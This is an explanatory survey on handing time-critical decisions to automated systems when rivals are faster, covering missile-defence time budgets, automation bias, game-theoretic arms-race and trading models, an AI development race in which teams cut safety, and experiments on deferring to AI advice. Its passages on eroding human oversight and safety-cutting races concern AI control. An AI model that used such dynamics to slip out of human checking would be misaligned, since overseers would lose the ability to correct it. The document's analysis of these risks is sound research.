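# Handing time-critical decisions to automated systems when rivals are faster

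## What it means to hand over a decision for lack of time

Organisations let machines make some consequential decisions because no person could make them in time. A warship's computers can launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a trading firm's software buys and sells shares faster than anyone can read a price, and a bank's fraud filter stops a payment before the money leaves. Much of this is old and fairly uncontroversial. The problem gets harder when the stakes are high and a rival creates the time pressure. Once one side automates, the other has less time to respond and may conclude that it must automate too. Soldiers, market regulators, engineers and lawyers use different words for the same things when they discuss this problem, so the terms need defining first.

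### The basic terms

A decision's time budget is the time between when the decision becomes necessary and when it is too late to matter. A driver who sees a child step into the road has a time budget of perhaps two seconds.

Delegation means letting an automated system choose and carry out an action, or letting it influence the choice so strongly that the person only confirms it. An airbag is a clear case. Decision-support software, which ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides, is a less clear one. An officer with an hour to study a recommendation has delegated little. If the same officer has ten seconds and more cases waiting, their approval may provide almost no check on the system, particularly since people tend to follow a machine's output, or miss what it fails to flag, without checking other evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have studied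 it in experiments.

People always delegate a particular task. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, warned against calling a whole machine "autonomous" without specifying the task it does autonomously. A toaster and a landmine both work by simple mechanical switches, with no human involved once they are on, but they raise different questions.

People can keep control of a delegated task in three ways:

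- Approval: a person approves each action. A bank clerk releases each flagged payment by hand.
- Supervision: a person watches and can stop the system. An operator sits at an air-defence console with a hold-fire switch within reach.
- Preset rules: a person only sets the system's rules beforehand. A trader fixes a maximum price before the market opens, and the software does the buying.

Military writers usually speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which corresponds closely enough.

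Preset limits restrict the situations in which a system may act alone, on what targets, in what amounts or for how long. One example is a cap on what a trading program may spend in a day. Weapons have such limits too. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot batteries among the weapons that can pick and engage targets "under defined conditions" without a person firing each shot.

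The last term is tight coupling, which means that one event in a system triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. For example, one program's sale can lower a price and trigger a second program's sale before anyone notices.

The form of control can change within a single engagement. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, retold a scenario from a US planning document for ship self-defence. Early in the evening, officers on three ships enter the rules under which their systems may engage. Later, a rogue aircraft launches missiles. The systems alert the officers, who assess the targets, engage in semi-automatic mode and then switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship, cut off from the shared data network, survives because its system fires without waiting for anyone. Engineers used this story to explain their design, so it is not evidence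 that the arrangement works. But it is a good guide to when they expected officers to exercise judgement, and much of that judgement came hours before the first launch, when the officers entered the rules.

American policy allows for this. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often cite it as if it did. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, would go further and have the department define human judgement across the whole engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. That seems sensible when there are only a few seconds to decide, but it puts a heavy burden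 on whoever writes the rules, who has to foresee the situation in which the weapon will fire.

### Why there is too little time

Sometimes a physical process is too fast for people to decide what to do. Certain faults in a nuclear reactor, for example, develop fully within seconds, though no opponent gains from them. Sometimes a rival is faster, as when two trading firms try to trade the same mispriced share and the slower one gets nothing. Sometimes there are too many decisions for the staff. A social-media company could spend an afternoon considering any one post, but it has millions of them.

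Only the case of the faster rival involves competitive speed pressure, which is pressure to decide faster because a rival who decides first gains at one's expense. This matters because the three cases need different remedies. More staff would relieve the pressure on the social-media company. An agreement or regulation that slowed both trading firms equally might do little harm to either, but no agreement can slow a reactor fault.

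Real cases combine physical limits with pressure from a rival, and missile defence is a clear example. Physics determines a given missile's flight time, but an opponent chose to make the missile fast and low-flying. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* describes reducing the defender's available time as one of the most effective ways to get through a defence. The attacker's designers do this with speed, low altitude and a small radar reflection, and the defender's designers respond with faster interceptors and higher, more powerful sensors. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), the US military began automating its air defences after the intense kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic air attack then sped up the work. Whitely traced later ship defences to the sinking of the Israeli destroyer *Elath* in the 1960s, the loss of HMS *Sheffield*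 in 1982 and the near loss of USS *Stark* in 1987, all caused by anti-ship missiles.

By 2015, at least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond, according to Scharre and Horowitz. A country would want such a system even if it faced only one old missile type that nobody ever improved, so the number of countries with these systems doesn't measure competitive pressure.

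A government can also shorten its own time to decide. In Whitely's scenario, the ships operate under highly restrictive rules of engagement to avoid sparking a war. Those rules discourage firing early and so leave the ships much less time to act later.

### A missile's time budget, worked through

A missile that flies just above the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close. If the radar first detects it at 27 km, the missile arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or in about 32 seconds at 850 metres per second.

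The captain gets very little of that time. Naval engineers divide the work into three steps: detect (find and track the target), control (identify it and decide whether to engage) and engage (destroy it) (Bath, 2020, *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*). The machinery takes time at each step. Boord and Hoffman use ten seconds in their examples for a system's reaction between detection and launch. The example here uses the same figure for everything in that interval except human thought: confirming the track, running the identification checks and readying the launcher. The interceptor also takes time to reach the missile. This example assumes that it averages 700 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. These round numbers are for illustration and describe no actual ship.

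| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to impact | 90 s | 32 s |
| First detection until the missile is 5 km away | 73 s | 26 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 7 s | 7 s |
| Less detection, identification and launch | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 56 s | 9 s |

The time a person has to decide is (R − d)/v − d/u − r, where R is the detection distance, d the distance at which the interception must happen, v the missile's speed, u the interceptor's speed and r the system's reaction time. A faster missile shortens only the first term, which is the total time available, so the person's time falls by a much larger proportion than the total. A missile less than three times as fast can leave the person less than a sixth of the time they had with the slower one.

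Nine seconds is enough time to press a button, but it may not be enough to consider whether the blip is an airliner. It also leaves no time to recover from a miss. Suppose the crew want to fire one interceptor, take three seconds to check whether it hit, and fire again if it missed. Against the slow missile, they would still have about 42 seconds for the first decision. Against the fast one, they would have to launch the first interceptor almost four seconds before the radar detected the missile.

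The illustration is close to what one commander has described. During the Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS, in an interview quoted by the Palestine Chronicle, that a missile hits about 75 seconds after launch and that a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot. The match is partly luck, because Cooper was talking about ballistic missiles and counting from launch. Still, his account suggests that there is barely enough time for human approval in missile defence when the missiles come singly and the crew is already on alert.

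In high-speed trading, a person has no time to step in before each trade. Races between firms last microseconds (millionths of a second), while a person needs about a fifth of a second to press a key on seeing a light. Someone can watch the stream of trades and halt the program, but this only prevents later trades. Only rules set in advance can control an individual trade.

### Wiener's warning and Bainbridge's ironies

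Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a December 1959 lecture. He discussed programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought such machines could slip out of control without being cleverer than people, by finishing a job before anyone understood how they were doing it. Human criticism would then come too late to be of use.

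Wiener argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch, and that with a fast enough machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they can't sense where their legs are. The same problem can arise when the machine isn't fast. In another example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output ruins its owner, who learns six months late that production should have stopped. The danger depends on how quickly the machine acts compared with how quickly people learn the results.

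Wiener concluded that if nobody can interfere once the machine has started, the purpose put into it must be exactly the one its owners want. He doubted that this would hold in a push-button war. Nobody could train a machine on real experience of such a war, so it would have to learn from war games, and it might then win on points even if the nation did not survive. His argument rests on analogy, with little data beyond the checkers programs, but it provides a usable test of supervision, which is whether the person can learn enough before the action is complete to know that it should stop.

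In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the role of the people expected to step in when an automated system fails. She was concerned mainly with control rooms in process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate and to take over when something went wrong. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has less, because skills fade without use. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but a captain with nine seconds to act would need to have it already.

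Supervising the machine is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a computer took over because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. A supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall, which is much weaker than what "supervision" usually means.

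Bainbridge's advice depended on the time available. If a process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is enough. If there is less time, responses practised on a realistic simulator may help the operator gain some. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A chemical company can make that choice about its own plant, but the choice is much harder when a rival is building the same thing.

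Bainbridge's paper is a short review that relies on studies of plant operators and pilots, so applying it to traders or generals is an extrapolation. Its central complaint has lasted, though. Strauch gave a much later article the same title, *Ironies of Automation*, with the subtitle *Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

### Whether the deadline is real

Wiener and Bainbridge mostly took the machine's pace as given, but in many civilian uses somebody chose it. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) separates several things that people lump together as "speed", and three of them matter most here. Duration is how long a judgement takes. Timing is when the judgement comes relative to the conduct it concerns, especially whether it comes before or after. Frequency is how often judgements happen.

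A content filter shows the difference between duration and timing. It can classify a post in a split second (duration), so it can block the post before anyone reads it (timing). But the evidence needed to judge the post may not exist yet. Susser imagines a message threatening to kill someone, which later posts reveal to be a friend's reaction to a surprise party. A faster or more accurate computer would not help much, because the rest of the conversation is missing. Frequency can cause a different problem. An ankle monitor that checks its wearer's location more often is only more precise, but a credit score that reacts to every purchase is no longer a judgement of someone's record and leaves them little chance to make up for a slip.

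The time budget is sometimes itself a choice, because someone has decided when an intervention would be "too late to matter". A bank that completes payments instantly has only an instant to stop a fraudulent one. It could hold payments overnight to allow more time, though this would annoy some customers. Susser argues that people largely control the pace of their technologies and can decide when speed is worth having. That is mostly right for the content filter and the bank. But a destroyer captain under fire has no such choice, and a trading firm can slow down only if it accepts losing to faster rivals. So when an organisation says it had no time for a human decision, one should ask who set the deadline and whether extending it would have given a rival any advantage.

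The evidence on these questions comes from formal models of rivalry, laboratory experiments and surveys, market data, accident investigations, reports from the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, legal and disciplinary records, and crisis simulations in which AI models make the decisions. Most of it concerns bounded reactions to a single event, such as intercepting one missile. Much less concerns strategic choices, meaning decisions about goals, escalation or long-term commitments.

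## Formal models of why rivals automate

Economists and strategists have built small mathematical models of the pressure to act faster than rivals. The modeller specifies what each side stands to gain or lose, then works out what self-interested sides would do. This can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not how large the gains and losses are in a real market or war.

### An example with two rivals

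Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each either keep a decision manual or delegate it to a machine. If only one delegates, that side is faster and gains g, while the slower side loses g. If both make the same choice, neither is faster and neither gains. A side that delegates also loses c, on average, from the machine's mistakes. With the illustrative values g = 10 and c = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

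| | B stays manual | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A stays manual | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| A delegates | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

If B stays manual, A gets 6 by delegating and 0 by staying manual. If B delegates, A gets −4 by delegating and −10 by staying manual. Delegating is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with −4, although both would have got 0 if they had stayed manual. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever g is greater than c. A bigger prize would not make either side better off, because their speeds cancel out and only the accident costs remain.

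The game changes if each side also loses d = 8 when two automated systems interact, as when two trading programs set off each other's sales. Both sides now get −12 if both delegate. A's best reply to a delegating B is therefore to stay manual and take −10, though A would still delegate against a manual B. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken once d exceeds g − c, which is 6 here. A smaller d lowers the payoff when both delegate but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma.

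Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one side delegates and the other holds back, but the payoffs don't determine which side delegates. In a third equilibrium, each side delegates at random with probability (g − c)/d, or three quarters. Both sides then delegate simultaneously 56% of the time, and each averages −7.5, which is worse than the −4 each got without the extra cost. So a known danger of interaction does not reliably keep the two sides from delegating.

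One side can decide the outcome by committing first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) pointed out that a firm commitment amounts to moving first. If A visibly and irreversibly hands its decision to a machine, B does best to stay manual, so A gains 6 and B loses 10. Both sides therefore race to automate first, even though they know it would be a disaster if both did.

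### Trading on news that everyone can see

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) modelled a race in which nobody has secret information and all the firms are equally fast. For example, if a share is worth $10.00, one trading firm might offer to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01, earning a cent whenever an ordinary investor accepts either offer. If public news, such as a jump in a closely related price, then lifts the share's value to $10.05, anyone who buys at the old $10.01 offer makes four cents at that firm's expense.

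All N firms see the news at the same moment. The posting firm sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other N − 1 firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, and each is equally likely to come first. The posting firm therefore cancels in time with probability 1/N and sells at the old price with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 50% with two firms and 90% with ten. The buyer's profit is called latency arbitrage because it comes from acting on public price information slightly before others can update their offers.

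The posting firm has to recover these losses from investors. Let L be the total that out-of-date offers would lose per day if the posting firm never cancelled them in time, and let S be its daily income from investors. The posting firm then makes S − L(N − 1)/N, and each of the others makes L/N. Any firm can switch roles, so both roles must be equally profitable, which requires S = L. The gap between the buying and selling prices widens or narrows until this holds. Investors therefore pay the full value of the latency arbitrage, however many firms compete for it.

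The firms then spend money on speed because each earns more by buying it, whatever the others do. Suppose L is 100, there are five firms, and a faster connection costs 12 a day. If nobody buys the connection, each firm makes 20. A firm that buys it alone wins every race and makes 88, assuming posted prices don't change. If all five buy it, they are equal again and make 8 each, but a firm that refuses while the other four buy makes nothing. All five therefore buy, and each makes 8 instead of 20. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which the loss comes from equipment costs instead of accidents.

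The race also continues as firms get faster. In the model, L depends on how often news arrives and how far it moves prices, so cutting everyone's reaction time from a thousandth of a second to a millionth doesn't reduce it. If new firms can enter, they will do so until each firm's share of L barely covers the cost of speed, and then nearly everything investors pay is spent on equipment.

In the 2015 journal version, the three economists proposed that the exchange collect orders over a short interval τ, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at one price. If the fast firms have a lead of δ over the posting firm, that lead matters only when news arrives so late in the interval that the fast firms can respond before the auction and the posting firm can't. That window has length δ, so a piece of news falls into it with probability δ/τ. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an interval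 of 100 milliseconds, the probability is 1 in 1,000. Even then, fast firms that want the same out-of-date offer must outbid one another in the auction, which pushes the price towards the share's new value.

No firm has to trust its rivals for batching to work, because the exchange slows them all at once. In a letter to the US regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching would take account of the limits of real computers and might make markets less vulnerable to very brief crashes. The second benefit is more speculative, because their model of the race doesn't include crashes.

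### Attacking out of fear

In these examples, each side would want to be faster even if it were sure its rival would stay slow. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined two sides that both prefer peace. He asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could act as a "multiplier", turning a small chance of attack into a large one, even between rational opponents.

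Suppose, in an example that is not Schelling's own, that each side has a 1% chance of attacking for its own reasons and adds to that half the chance it sees of being attacked. The two chances settle at 2%, because 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If each side adds nine tenths instead of half, they settle at 10%.

But rational sides may not respond by degrees like this. Suppose that a side loses 20 if it attacks first, and that if it waits, it loses 100 if the other side attacks and nothing otherwise. It should wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 20%, and attack if the chance is higher. If two sides know this about each other and each starts out thinking the chance of an attack is 1%, both will wait and their fear won't compound. Their fear can compound if they are unsure of each other's thresholds or if their warning systems make mistakes.

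Technology can lower the breaking point. If better weapons cut the loss from attacking first from 20 to 5, a 5% chance that the rival will attack is enough to justify going first. Schelling warned of this danger in *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted by Athenarium, when he wrote about military technology that puts "a premium on haste" in a crisis. A crisis alert can add to the danger. Schelling thought that accidental war became more likely as tension rose, because each side had more reason to react quickly to an ambiguous signal.

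Schelling also saw that the risk of a crisis getting out of hand could deter an opponent from starting one, even if nobody would deliberately choose war. Someone could use this to defend automatic retaliation, but Schelling compared getting through such a crisis to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which is no evidence that the next round is safe.

Schelling's remedy, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, was to make haste unnecessary by having forces that could survive an attack. A side with such forces can take a few minutes to check whether an alarm is real, and, in a passage that Isegoria reproduces, he noted that an enemy who knows this can wait too. In the two-rival example, this corresponds to a smaller g. If being first gained only 3 and being second lost only 3, a loss of 4 from accidents would be enough to keep both sides manual. Schelling acknowledged a difficulty with this remedy.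 Having fewer weapons means fewer accidents, but a side with too few may feel that it must use them quickly.

### Racing with fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

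Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and lower safety makes a disaster more likely if it does, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, capability matters so much that teams take every precaution.

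Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
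| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger, and so does having fewer teams in these cases. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually increases it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell when taking such risks would help it win. However, when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know all the teams' capabilities than for each team to know only its own.

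This model describes a race to build a system, so it applies only indirectly to a captain with nine seconds to act. It better fits an organisation deciding how long to test a system before using it. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, which is more realistic for a decisive technology than for something like a fraud filter.

### When the slower side gains too

A faster rival does not always hurt the slower side. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models two sellers of similar products, one of which has software that lets it change its price more often than the other. In the paper's worked example, each seller has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

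If the fast seller can react halfway through the period, its most profitable reply is always (1 + the slow seller's price)/2, which undercuts any price above 1. The slow seller knows that the software will soon respond to any price cut, so it competes less hard than it would against a fixed price. It charges 1.2, and the fast seller charges 1.1. The slow seller earns 1.08 and the fast one 1.21, so both do better than before at their customers' expense. If the fast seller can react instantly, the prices rise to 1.5 and 1.25, and the earnings to about 1.13 and 1.56.

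If both sellers buy the faster software, they each charge 1 and earn 1 again. A seller would pay up to 21% of its profit to become the fast one when both are slow, and up to 8% to become the slow one when both are fast. The sellers therefore settle on unequal speeds, as in the game of chicken, except that the slower seller also gains from the difference.

Brown and MacKay qualified this result by noting that prices can stay high even when both sellers are equally fast, if both commit to software that sets prices by a rule based on the other's price. Still, their example is a good reason to doubt any organisation that says it must automate simply because a rival has. The case for automating depends on whether the rival's speed takes something from the slower side, as in the trading race, or changes how both compete.

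### How a population stops checking

The delegation-verification dilemma extends the question from a few rivals to a whole population. The players in Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, are people who use AI in their work. Each can follow one of five strategies:

- treat the AI's output as something to argue with, and accept only what they can justify themselves
- develop the work jointly with the AI over several rounds
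- let the AI produce the work, then audit it before use
- check only when the stakes are high
- accept the output by default.

As they gain experience, people switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who care mainly about output tend to drift towards accepting answers by default, particularly because mistakes are harder to notice in fluent answers.

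Hila then reduces the choice to a prisoner's dilemma between responsible use, which involves checking, and delegation. A person does best by delegating while others check, next best if everyone checks, worse if everyone delegates, and worst by checking while others delegate. Hila describes three states a population might settle into. In "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because they can't keep up with everyone else. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to document where their work came from and penalise those who don't.

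The equation for lock-in adapts the economist Brian Arthur's work on how inferior technologies persist. A person's benefit from delegating is P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of people who delegate, P the quality of the results, C the effort and r the advantage of working the same way as others. Quality eventually falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

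An example with 100 people shows how a group can get stuck delegating even though everyone would be better off checking. Delegated work has quality 80 − 0.4n, where n is the number of people delegating, and takes effort 4. Checked work has quality 90 and takes effort 6. Each person's payoff is quality divided by effort, plus 0.2 for every person using the same method, including themselves. If everyone checks, each gets 90/6 + 20 = 35, and a lone delegator would get about 20. If everyone delegates, each gets 40/4 + 20 = 30, and a lone checker would get about 15. The tipping point is 50 delegators. Above it, people keep switching to delegation until everyone delegates and gets 30, and then nobody can gain by switching back alone.

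This illustration isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because delegating has no advantage when everyone else checks. Hila uses both tipping points and the prisoner's dilemma, but they call for different remedies. A population that has passed a tipping point needs one push large enough to bring it back across, while a prisoner's dilemma needs rules that stay in force. Hila gives no estimates to show which better describes real workplaces. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the long-run dynamics of delegation to AI among the questions for future research.

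### Relaxing the assumptions

Much of the restraint in the two-rival example depends on the assumption that each side bears the full cost of its own accidents. Suppose that cost is 15. A side that bears all of it will stay manual, because the prize is only 10. If bystanders bear two thirds, the side's share falls to 5 and it delegates. Shifting costs to outsiders can also turn the game of chicken back into a prisoner's dilemma. If outsiders bear three quarters of the interaction cost of 8, each side's payoff when both delegate is −6, which is better than the −10 from staying manual while the rival delegates. But making delegators bear the full cost would not end every race, since the teams in the AI model cut safety even though they suffer from their own disasters.

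Rivals also rarely know the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A will automate if it believes its own gain exceeds its own accident cost, even if it knows nothing about B's. Both sides can therefore delegate by mistake. If accidents are rare, a firm may go a year without one and put the cost at 4 when it is really 12. At 12, it would have done better to stay manual whatever its rival did. Restraint in chicken is more fragile because it requires each side to know about the interaction cost, which nobody can observe directly until both systems are running. In Schelling's model, the two sides' uncertainty about each other's breaking point allows fear to compound. Ignorance helps only in the AI race, where the teams don't know about capabilities but still know how many rivals they have and how much skill matters.

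Communication helps most where neither side wants to go first. In the 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could cooperate with an enemy against surprise attack without giving up a serious military policy. In chicken, the sides could agree to take turns delegating, for an average payoff of −2 each. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, talk changes nothing, because each side gains by breaking its promise.

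Rivals can sustain a promise not to automate if they face each other repeatedly. Suppose both sides stay manual until one cheats, after which both delegate forever. The cheater gains 6 once and then loses 4 in every later round, so restraint holds if each side values the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. This is plausible for two firms that meet every day, but much less so if being first could win a war outright. Communication can backfire. Armstrong and colleagues find that sharing information about capabilities in the AI race usually raises the risk, though they recommend building trust and note that secrecy would make this harder.

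The last assumption is that rivals can see each other's speed. It doesn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma played once, since delegating is best whatever the rival does, but restraint in the repeated game depends on it. If a side can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices, the weight each side must give the next round for restraint to hold rises from 60% to about 77%. In chicken, A gains no advantage from a commitment that B can't see, and both may delegate and end up at −12.

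In the original model, the slow seller raises its price because it foresees the software's reaction, but the result can hold without that foresight. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, also considered a slow seller that sees only its own prices and profits and moves its price in whichever direction raises profit. The fast seller's software can cut its price whenever the slow seller does, so the slow seller's price cuts seem to win few customers. The slow seller learns to charge more without finding out that it has a faster rival.

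## Experiments and surveys on racing, time pressure and reliance on machines

Experiments can test whether people behave as the formal models predict. They can also measure quantities assumed in the models, such as how often a hurried person accepts a machine's mistake.

### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 338 of them. Each person played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. If both chose the safe move, each earned 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and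 the other earned 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an average of nine rounds.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

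The table gives the average points a player would earn over nine rounds if both players stuck to one kind of move. The last column shows what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
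| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

None of the three versions is quite a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, the unsafe move is better whatever the rival does, but two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's move, and both earn far more if both play safe than if both play unsafe.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They then added the 10% group, which played unsafe more often than either of the other groups. However, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

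Participants who had chosen riskier gambles before the race weren't more likely to play unsafe either. Each had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. A single choice is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The best predictor of unsafe play was the rival's previous move. If a participant had a 50% chance of playing unsafe after the rival played safe, the estimates imply a chance of about 70% after the rival played unsafe. This may overstate how directly people reacted. A second analysis allowed for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others throughout, and the association was then less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

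The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the participant's first move. But by the same estimates, a lead made another unsafe move slightly more likely for someone who had just played unsafe against a safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

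### A model of players who copy

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which each player follows one of four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

When two players meet, they compare earnings, and a player earning f₁ adopts the strategy of one earning f₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))), where β measures how strongly people respond to differences in earnings. Occasionally, a player switches strategy at random instead.

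With a high β, Always Unsafe dominates the population when the maximum risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival can beat it with a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who opens with an unsafe move and then plays safe beats an Always Safe rival by half a step. This player has a 10% chance of a setback and averages about 99 points, compared with 59 for two safe players.

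Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it loses to a rival who always plays unsafe. It falls half a step behind at the start and never catches up, so it can neither win nor suffer a setback. It keeps about 17 points, while a player who matched the rival from the start would average 7. Losing on purpose helps only because the winner's accident does not harm the loser. In the AI race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster caused by the winner is at least as bad for the loser as losing, so losing would not offer this protection.

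The model reproduces the broad pattern of results, with more unsafe play at 10% than at the two higher levels. But it fits best when β is only 0.01. At that value, a player who meets someone earning 10 points more copies them 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The strategies also depend only on the rival's last move, not on who is ahead. The model therefore shows how copying could sustain unsafe play, but it provides no separate evidence about the effect of falling behind.

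### Wrong advice and a countdown

Participants in the race competed against a rival but had up to two minutes for each move, so they were under little time pressure. Some experiments on automated advice set a countdown but include no rival.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate for the same images. The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and often far from correct for the rest. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

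Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without it followed it to a wrong answer. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each, but the countdown made the mistakes larger, increasing the average error in these wrong answers from 19 to 28 percentage points.

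The experts also gave the AI's advice more weight when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues scored each answer from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so experts were swayed by wrong advice in more than 7% of the cases where they received it. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway. On average, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth. However, when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with it, they moved from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

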